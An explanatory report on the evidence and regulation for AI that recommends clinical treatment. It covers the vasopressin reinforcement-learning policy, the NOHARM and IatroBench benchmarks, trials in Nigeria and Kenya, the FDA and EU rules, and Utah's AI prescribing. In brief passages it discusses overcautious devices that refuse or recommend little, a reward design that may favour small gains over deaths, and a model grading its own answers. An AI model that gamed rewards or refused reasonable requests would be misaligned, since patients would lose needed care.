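Researchers have tested very few authorized AI devices for their effect on patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. The study linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had been studied with a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, stroke, readmission or quality of life.

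Abulibdeh and colleagues may have missed some trials, because they relied on links on the FDA's summary pages and an automated search for publications. They also excluded physiological measurements, including time in range, the main measure in most of the insulin trials. Most of the devices (78%) are for radiology, and only three of the 34 trials concerned treatment. Most of the evidence on AI that recommends treatment therefore comes from elsewhere, mainly from research systems and general-purpose language models.

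### Treatment policies learned from intensive-care records

Intensive-care doctors adjust drugs hour by hour, and hospitals record much of what they do. Researchers have therefore used reinforcement learning to derive treatment rules, or policies, from these records. The best-known early example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Death rates were lowest among patients whose recorded doses matched its recommendations. This may be because those doses were better or because the patients who received them were easier to treat.

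In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) addressed the narrower question of when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. They trained a model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. Every hour, it recommends whether to start vasopressin, based on the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and current treatment. During training, it lost points when a patient died and gained points for improvements such as a lower norepinephrine dose.

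They then compared its choices with those of doctors at 227 other hospitals, who had treated 10,217 patients:

| | Doctors | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock to starting it | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose when starting it (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Patients whose treatment matched the policy had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital than those whose treatment did not (95% confidence interval, 9% to 27%). This estimate compares average outcomes under the policy with those under current care, but no doctor had followed the policy.

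The point system may also have given the model the wrong priorities. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) report in *ABC'S of AI* that the model lost 20 points for a death and gained one for a reduction in norepinephrine. They warn that small rewards, repeated over many hours, could outweigh the penalty for death.

### Why past records can mislead

To score a policy on past records, analysts look for patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done. They give extra weight to those whose treatment was unusual for patients like them, so that the matching patients can represent all the patients in the records.

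When a policy makes a long series of decisions, few patients will have received the treatment it recommends at every step. Suppose a policy chooses a dose every four hours and doctors agree with it half the time. After ten decisions, only about one patient in 1,000 will have had the recommended dose every time, or about ten patients in 10,000 records. The problem is milder for vasopressin, because starting it is a single step. But the policy would have given the drug to 87% of patients and doctors gave it to 31%, so at least 56% of patients never got the drug when the policy would have given it.

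More records would help with that problem, but not with unrecorded differences between patients. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records and vasopressin has no effect on survival. Half get the right antibiotic at once, and 30% of them die. The other half get it late, and 50% die. The doctors who are quick with antibiotics also start vasopressin early in 70% of their patients, compared with 30% for the slower doctors. The death rate is then 36% with early vasopressin and 44% without it. If the records leave out the timing of antibiotics, early vasopressin will seem to save eight lives per hundred patients, and a policy of giving it to everyone will wrongly look beneficial.

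Murray and colleagues point out that the vasopressin study did not record antibiotics, culture results or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. Kalimouttou and colleagues ran several checks for bias from unrecorded factors like these. One check found that, to explain the result, such a factor would need to be linked to both vasopressin and death by a risk ratio of about 1.46, which is fairly weak. Both links are stronger than that in the antibiotic example.

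A pooled analysis of earlier randomized trials, cited by Murray and colleagues, found a relative risk of death of 0.95 with vasopressin and similar drugs (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials did not test the learned policy's timing, so they do not refute it, but they give reason to doubt that timing alone would bring a much larger benefit.

It is also unclear whether the model adds anything to a simple instruction to start vasopressin early. The simple rules that Kalimouttou and colleagues compared it with started the drug late, for example when the norepinephrine dose passed 0.7. Murray and colleagues suggest 0.25 as a fairer threshold. In *CHEST Physician*'s "Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality", the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than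 clinicians do.

Randomized trials are now testing early vasopressin, but with fixed thresholds instead of the learned policy. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes one that assigns hospitals to start the drug at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of either 0.1 or 0.4. It was due to finish in July 2026 and must report by July 2027, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes another, at the Cleveland Clinic, that compares early with standard timing and uses an alert to prompt doctors. The case for the policy will be much weaker if early vasopressin proves no better, but even if it proves better, hospitals may not need the model because a fixed threshold could be enough.

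### Grading advice against a list of actions

Language models can recommend almost any action, so many researchers grade the models' written advice instead of following patients. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The 2026 version covers 4,249 possible actions in these cases, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug.

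Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, with higher ratings for actions that belong in the plan. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above is a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below is a harm of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Another AI system compares each model's advice with the list of rated actions, and that system agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

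In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended giving the dose more slowly, with drugs to reduce the reaction. The researchers present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, and the clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. Recommending nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases, a higher rate than that of any model. The tests ran around the middle of 2026, so they do not cover the strongest models now available.

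These figures come from grading advice against an ideal plan rather than current care. If an AI fails to mention a blood test that the doctor would also have forgotten, the benchmark counts a harm, although the patient is no worse off than without the AI. If the doctor would have ordered the test, the omission harms the patient only if the AI's answer leads the doctor to drop it. The grading was also strict. An action that a plan implied but did not state often counted as missing, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up.

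*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models. Average scores for harm by omission ranged from 0.79 for Claude Opus to 2.28 for Llama 4 Maverick, while no model averaged more than 0.61 for harm by commission. But Opus also did the scoring, so another judge needs to confirm that it had the lowest omission score.

The NOHARM researchers also ran a randomized study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored higher on average when they had access to AI. But physicians who used the AI exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average and left out many of its good suggestions. They still scored below leading models working alone.

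Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues calculate that physicians would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4, if they had added everything the AI recommended to their own plans. In a clinic, each addition would also cost money and take time, but the physicians who rated the actions were told to ignore both. The study had no patients, so it cannot show whether a higher score would have improved anyone's health.

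### Graders who have examined the patient

A physician who grades a written plan usually knows only what the record contains. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a plan, and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both plans without being told which was which. The AI's advice never affected anyone's care, so this study too measured physicians' grades and not patient outcomes.

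The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the AI's comments, and in 95% of visits they said the AI helped them provide better care. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the AI reduced that share by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

The physicians judged the two plans equally harmful for 51% of patients. For the rest, they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often than the original. So for nearly a quarter of patients, a physician who had examined them thought the revision had made the plan worse. Some of these judgements must be noise, since physicians tended to be harsher on whichever plan they read first. But this comparison comes closer to counting counterfactual harm than an average score does, because the health worker wrote both plans for the same patient.

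Senior doctors from a university and teaching hospital then reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients. The researchers chose these patients for high estimated harm or a large change between the two plans, so they were not typical cases.

| Problem in the plan | Senior doctors: without AI, change with AI | Treating physicians: without AI, change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63%, −15.8 points | 93%, −3.6 points |
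| Risk of short-term harm | 50%, −12.5 points | 91%, −5.0 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20%, −8.4 points | 47%, −6.5 points |

All the improvements the senior doctors saw were statistically significant, but none of those the treating physicians saw were. The two groups' estimates for long-term harm are close, so the small sample explains part of the contrast. But when the groups compared the plans directly, only the senior doctors clearly favoured the revised ones.

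Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more treatment. The senior doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians, who had met the patients, may have had good reason to doubt that more treatment would work.

Laboratory tests gave a more objective check. With the AI, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They missed about as many cases of each condition as before.

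The health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The FDA relied partly on clinicians to reject unsafe insulin advice when it authorized the DreaMed Advisor Pro. Specialists may reject unsafe advice reliably, but the Kano results suggest that less trained staff may not.

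### Penda Health: fewer errors in the notes

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its software, AI Consult, checks the record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one comes with advice, and a red alert stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. The clinician makes every decision.

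*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and seven of the study's authors worked for OpenAI.

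Patients' own reports differed much less between the groups. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The published error reductions imply that reviewers found a treatment error in roughly 55% of visits without the AI. Most of those errors evidently did not stop patients from feeling better soon afterwards, so even a large drop in the errors reviewers find might barely change short-term outcomes.

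The study also found no safety report in which the AI's advice had actively caused harm. Such reports depend on somebody connecting the harm to the advice, which may not happen if the AI wrongly reassures a clinician and the patient gets worse at home.

### The randomized trial in Kenya

Agweyu and his colleagues then tested AI Consult in a trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. They also recorded serious adverse events and had a panel grade a sample of the AI's advice, so the trial covered all three kinds of evidence.

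| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The result probably reversed because randomizing clinicians left the groups unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. The confidence interval for the adjusted result ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

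As in the earlier study, the records looked better with AI. The odds of reviewers giving a higher rating to the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the notes were about 1.7 times as high for clinicians with AI. Agweyu and colleagues take this as strong evidence of better care. The Kano study is a reason for more caution, because reviewers who only read the notes may mistake better documentation for better decisions. The Kenyan trial found no clear difference in the use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs or the treatment of high blood pressure, but spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the AI cost to run.

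The panel graded 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and rated 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts and partly followed another 57.3%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases, which suggests they ignored a lot of good advice.

In the earlier Penda study, the share of visits with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If the rate in the trial was also about 35%, clinicians received a questionable red alert for roughly 1.5% of patients, or about 70 people in the AI group. The trial does not show how many of them were worse off as a result.

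### What the null result can exclude

The trial can rule out a large average effect on short-term treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the AI led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If their adjustment is sound, the AI is unlikely to have caused more than about one additional failure per 1,000 patients on average.

The trial cannot rule out that the AI harmed more patients than the limit on the average effect suggests and helped just as many others. In the AI group, 2.2% of patients had a treatment failure, so the AI could have harmed up to about 22 per 1,000, far above that limit.

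Rare, severe harms are harder to rule out. The confidence interval for death or hospital admission runs from 70% lower odds to 94% higher. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI, but even if they were right every time, with zero cases among 4,693 patients the true rate could still be as high as about six per 10,000. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so at that rate the AI would cause over 200 serious events a year.

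According to Agweyu and colleagues, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events. Penda's clinics have that many visits in a little over three months, but the team judged a trial of that size infeasible and did not extend this one.

Fourteen days is also too short to show the effects of untreated high blood pressure or diabetes. Clinicians with AI newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without it, though chance could explain the difference. They also classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the AI had recognized that some patients who would otherwise have been classified as at risk already had the disease. If the AI had instead led clinicians to overlook these patients, the damage might take years to appear.

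The result also applies to GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. A better model might give fewer unsafe recommendations, but clinicians might also follow it more often and check it less, so it could help or harm patients more.

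## What do regulators now ask of AI that recommends or takes clinical actions?

A US company could probably sell a tool like Penda's AI Consult without running a trial. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease usually counts as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

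- It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or recommends options.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software.

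Because AI Consult only advises clinicians, a similar tool that also showed the basis for its advice could meet all four criteria.

The rule about data puts tools that do similar jobs in different categories. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern. Software that recommends insulin doses from sensor readings is therefore a device, even if a doctor approves every dose. Software for patients also falls outside the exemption, even if it uses simple data.

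None of the criteria concerns patient outcomes. The exemption relies on clinicians to reject bad advice, but the law requires only that the software let them check it. The health workers in Kano could also check the AI's advice, but they were poor at judging which advice to follow.

### When software names a single treatment

Many treatment rules return one treatment instead of a list. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single, specific output as a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). Under the revised guidance of January 2026, software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the criterion on recommendations. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other requirements.

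Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not changed its reading of the law. Software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device, and the FDA could resume enforcing the rules without a new act of Congress.

The guidance pairs examples of software that the FDA will leave alone with versions that it will still regulate:

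| Device rules not enforced | Device rules enforced |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a treatment plan, possibly with drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment | Also analyses the patient's PET scans |
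| Summarizes a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image itself |

In each of these pairs, the regulated version uses a different kind of data or makes a more urgent prediction. But the wrong antibiotic can do just as much damage whether or not the software analysed spectroscopy data.

Covington notes that the FDA does not define how a developer should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. Suppose antibiotic A cures 90% of patients with certain characteristics and antibiotic B cures 86%. The standard treatment rule, which picks the treatment with the best average outcome, would name A alone. If B counts as inappropriate because it is second best, the policy covers almost any such rule. If B is also appropriate, the developer has to list both drugs or follow the device rules. Doctors can treat many infections with more than one drug, but the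 FDA's own antibiotic example does not clarify whether a second-best drug counts as appropriate.

The binge-eating case that Flathers and colleagues gave to language models raises a similar problem, because psychological therapy is an alternative to the only approved drug. Whether a program may recommend the drug alone depends on whether the options include everything a clinician could offer or only drugs. Developers have to judge this themselves, because the FDA does not review software that the policy covers.

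The rules for urgent decisions are also unclear. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the language that automatically classed software for time-critical decisions as a device, but left it in at least one place. The example of a 24-hour prediction suggests that the FDA would still regulate a system like the vasopressin policy, which makes hourly recommendations for patients in shock.

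### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI (systems, such as language models, that produce new text or other content). On its web page, the agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence companies will have to submit. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

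The FDA's paper starts from the difficulty of testing software whose inputs, outputs and underlying model can all vary. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA cites proposals to assess such software somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, through examinations, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. As with doctors, no test could cover every situation a chatbot might face.

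How much testing a device needs would depend on two things: how far it directs or takes action, and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. The scale for action runs from general information, through telling the user what to do and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples from the paper:

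| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user what to do | Use hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Go to the emergency department, or stay at home, with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower the risk. A conversation can begin with general information and end with instructions, so testers would have to examine whole conversations. Advice for patients may carry more risk than the same advice for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

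*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares this framework to the usual assessment of device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software acts more independently, people have less opportunity to catch its errors, so an error is more likely to injure someone. But formal supervision may be a poor guide to how many errors people catch. If a clinician approves every recommendation without checking it, a supervised system exposes patients to the same errors as an autonomous one.

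The framework's measure of how severe a wrong output is also doesn't depend on what patients would have got otherwise. A chatbot that gives bad advice about chest pain is high-risk whether its users would otherwise have called a nurse or searched the internet. That is reasonable for deciding how much testing to require, but regulators still need something to compare the test results with.

### Examinations for a device

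Testing would begin with benchmarks, which are standard sets of cases that a device can work through quickly without patients. The FDA wants developers to test the finished product as users will meet it, rather than the language model inside it. Innolitics lists the ten abilities that the paper proposes to test, though each device would need only those relevant to its use and risk:

- **Safety:** recognizing emergencies, staying within its intended role, and admitting uncertainty.
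- **Clinical skill:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, and communication.
- **Consistency:** giving stable answers when a question is repeated or reworded, and performing well for different groups of patients.
- **Acting as an agent:** planning and carrying out a task in several steps.

Several of these tests would catch failures that researchers have already found in treatment rules. The test of reworded questions resembles one by Gourabathina and colleagues, who changed the style of patients' messages. A test by patient group might have revealed that COAG's warfarin algorithm gave worse doses for Black patients, if the test cases had included patients with the genetic variants it did not account for.

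A device would also fail the safety tests for excessive caution, such as sending everyone to the emergency department or refusing reasonable questions. Otherwise, a company could pass by making its device recommend very little. In the NOHARM benchmark, most of the severe errors were omissions.

The graders, including any that are language models, would have to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. IatroBench would not meet that standard, since Claude Opus scored its own answers along with those of other models. The FDA also recognizes that public benchmarks can leak into a model's training data, become too easy, or fail to represent real patients.

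### Confirmation in the clinic

Because benchmarks may not show how a device performs in practice, the FDA proposes a further step, which it calls clinical confirmation. A company could choose among five methods, depending on the device and its risk:

| Method | What happens | Does the device affect patients' care? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device works through past patients' information | No |
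| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a working clinic, but its outputs stay hidden from those giving care | No |
| Standardized patients | Actors play patients | No |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases | Not necessarily |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients as the study proceeds, sometimes in a randomized trial | Usually |

Most of these methods test a device without letting it affect anyone's care, so they can assess only the quality of its decisions, not its effect on patients' health. The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary for every device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not match levels of risk with levels of evidence, so a developer cannot tell from it which devices would need a trial.

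When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The median clinician is closer to current care. A panel with time to discuss a case may reach a better decision than most patients would get, so a device could do worse than the panel and still improve on current care.

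Either comparison can hide new mistakes. Suppose a typical clinician makes serious errors in 10 of 100 test cases and the device makes them in 8. The device does better overall, but all 8 of its errors could be in cases the clinician got right. The overlap is easy to count because both can answer the same cases. The FDA's list of abilities and methods does not include this count, which in any case would not show how many patients would be worse off.

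The FDA acknowledges that some of these studies may be too small to show an effect on the usual measures of effectiveness, and asks how large they should be. Even the trial at Penda's clinics, with more than 9,000 patients, was too small to rule out rare, severe harms. More basically, Lenz notes that the paper does not explain how a company should derive its pass mark for software whose outputs vary.

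### Testing after approval

The discussion paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for a decline in performance. The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring medical software to market, strongly favours the trade. A study before approval tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Delaying some of the testing would also help small companies that might otherwise run out of money before they have a product to sell.

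Lenz is more doubtful that the FDA will agree to it. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed post-approval data to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. The FDA did order a large follow-up study of Control-IQ, though that was in addition to a randomized trial.

The case for monitoring is strongest for failures that appear in the device's own output, such as a wrong dose or a missed emergency. It is weaker for effects on health, because everyone in the monitored group uses the device. If 2.3% of users die, the company cannot tell from that figure whether 2.0% or 2.6% would have died without the device. Comparisons with earlier patients may mislead. The Kano study also suggests that clinicians who review sampled outputs without meeting the patients may overrate the advice.

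Devices can also change after approval. A company may update its device's software, or the developer of the language model inside the device may change the model. The FDA is considering several ways to handle this, from internal record-keeping to requiring its permission before a change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one existing option, the predetermined change control plan, which lets a company make certain changes it has specified in advance without applying again.

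Model developers could also give the FDA a confidential file with information such as how they trained a model, its known failures, and whether they will announce updates. Companies that build devices on the model could then refer the FDA to that file. The scheme would be voluntary, and the FDA asks how to make it useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The scheme could also help researchers such as Flathers and colleagues, who could not pin most of the models they tested to a fixed version.

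### When the software acts alone

AI agents can carry out a series of steps and use other software, such as looking up a test result, choosing a drug and sending an order to a pharmacy. The FDA asks whether agents need extra testing or oversight because people have fewer chances to intervene, but it does not propose separate rules for them. The proposed benchmark would test whether an agent keeps its plans within safe limits, detects when a tool returns an error, and stops for human approval before taking an irreversible action.

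A closed-loop insulin controller also acts without approval for each dose, but it can take only a few kinds of action, and its designers can limit each one. An agent that can use many tools may combine individually harmless steps into a harmful result, so limits on single actions offer less protection.

According to Innolitics, in December 2025 the FDA cleared software from a company called UpDoc that uses a language model to converse with patients, while clinical decisions follow a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. This is the closest thing to a precedent for a clinical AI agent, though the software has less autonomy than an agent. Evaluators have a clear treatment rule to assess, but the model could still misinterpret what a patient says.

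### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they offer conflicting advice. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. A separate AMA statement, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor*, distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. That distinction fits poorly with a plan to examine software somewhat as medicine examines doctors.

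Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and clinicians want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that developers are best able to evaluate their own products. If they are right that clinicians cannot do this well, there is also less reason to exempt software on the grounds that a clinician can review its advice.

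In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports assessing risk by how independently the software acts and with what consequences, but it wants the framework refined. It wants clinician oversight to be central and asks the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition. The Chamber warns that badly judged rules could delay useful products or discourage investment.

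Lawyers have questioned whether the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the US, the states license doctors, while the FDA regulates the products they use. An AI that makes its own prescribing decisions does not fit neatly into either system.

The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency also aims to finish its guidance on what companies should submit for AI devices in general and how they should manage those devices after approval. A draft would still go through another round of comments, and FDA guidance is not legally binding even when final.

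### Utah's prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has gone further than the FDA by letting an AI system make prescribing decisions. The state can waive some of its laws for companies that want to test AI, and in January 2026 it announced an agreement that lets a system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The system asks about the patient's health and medicines, then renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. At launch it covered about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections.

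In the first phase, physicians review the system's decisions. At launch, the plan was for them to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system could renew drugs in that class without a doctor checking each one. If the physicians found no dangerous renewals among those 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, which would be a weak guarantee for a drug class with many thousands of renewals.

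Doctronic's best-known published data come from urgent care rather than renewals. The company compared its AI with clinicians in 500 cases and reported that their treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of cases, though their leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. This agreement does not show how patients fared. Urgent care is also a poor test of renewals, where the danger may be a slow change in kidney function that the patient has not noticed.

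A doctor's decision about the same renewal also differs somewhat from current care. Some patients run out of medicine while they wait for an appointment, and a quick renewal could help them. For other patients, a doctor takes their blood pressure or orders a blood test at the appointment and notices that the drug is no longer safe. The AI could harm these patients by renewing the drug without an appointment, even if its answer matches what a doctor would decide from the same questionnaire. To measure the overall effect, Utah would need to compare patients who have access to the system with similar patients who do not.

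Utah's medical licensing board has called for a halt to the experiment, but in October 2026 the state opened a path for AI to issue first prescriptions, starting with acne. First prescriptions require more of the AI than renewals, which continue a treatment that a clinician has already chosen and the patient has already taken. For a first prescription, the AI has to recognize the condition, choose a drug and rule out reasons not to use it. Treatment can be risky even when the disease is mild, since some acne drugs can cause serious birth defects.

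### Europe's two sets of rules

The European Union has no general exemption for software that gives clinicians advice they can check. Under its 2017 medical device regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally class IIa or higher. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible damage. An antibiotic recommender that the FDA would not regulate would therefore need to be assessed in the EU by a notified body, an independent organization that checks whether devices comply with the law.

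The manufacturer must provide a clinical evaluation that weighs the benefits against the risks and considers the other treatments available. This is closer to a comparison with current care than anything in the US exemption, but it need not be randomized. The law requires a clinical study for class III devices, with exceptions. For lower classes, existing data may be enough.

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate and robust. A developer could meet these duties without showing that patients do better.

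The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for these duties in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. The following month it also proposed regulating medical AI mainly through device law, so that manufacturers would not face two overlapping sets of rules. Neither date has arrived, so for now most of the requirements come from the device regulation.

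### Outcomes and patients made worse off

The US and European rules differ most in which software they cover. They differ less in what they require companies to find out about patients:

| Rules | Comparison with current care | Evidence on patients' outcomes | Count of patients made worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| US device rules | Depends on the device; many companies compare it with an earlier device | Depends on the device and its risk | Not required |
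| FDA discussion paper (not policy) | Possible comparison with clinicians' decisions | Only for some devices | Not proposed |
| Utah's first-phase review | Physicians check the AI's decisions | The review does not measure them | The review cannot provide one |
| EU device regulation | Must consider other treatments | Clinical data, but not always a trial | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Not required | Not required | Not required |

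Even full device regulation often produces little evidence on outcomes, since few authorized AI devices have been tested in trials. Both the US and the EU require manufacturers to report serious injuries linked to their devices. These reports can reveal a fault like the false alarms in Tandem's pumps, but are much less likely to reveal that an AI's advice has slightly raised the death rate from a common disease. Software that meets the US exemption is not legally a device, so its makers do not have to file device injury reports.

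## How should a trial measure the harm done by an AI's recommendations?

The trial at Penda's clinics could not rule out that the AI had harmed as many as 22 patients in every 1,000. A trial can narrow that range a great deal if it identifies the patients whose treatment the AI changed. To do this, clinicians in both arms write down what they plan to do before they see any advice. The AI then produces a recommendation for every patient. Clinicians in one arm can read it, but in the control arm the software stores it without showing it to anyone who treats the patient.

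### Where harm can occur

Suppose that the AI disagrees with the clinician's plan for 15% of patients, and that clinicians who see the advice always follow it. The trial finds these rates of treatment failure:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Failure with usual care | Failure with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agrees with the plan | 85% | 8% | 8% |
| Discordant cases | 15% | 20% | 8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 9.8% | 8.0% |

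Based on the bottom row alone, the AI could have harmed up to 8% of all patients, because everyone whose treatment failed with the AI might have done well without it. But the AI did not change treatment for 85% of patients. If it could not have harmed them, any harm must be among the other 15%, the discordant cases. Treatment failed with the AI in 8% of these cases, so the AI could have harmed at most 1.2% of all patients (8% of 15%). A regulator with a harm limit of 2% would have to reject the AI based on the first figure but could accept it based on the second.

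The range for the benefit rate also narrows, from 1.8–9.8% to 1.8–3.0%. Both ranges hold regardless of how a patient's outcome with the AI relates to their outcome without it. If the two outcomes were independent among the discordant cases, the harm rate would be 0.96%, not much below the worst case.

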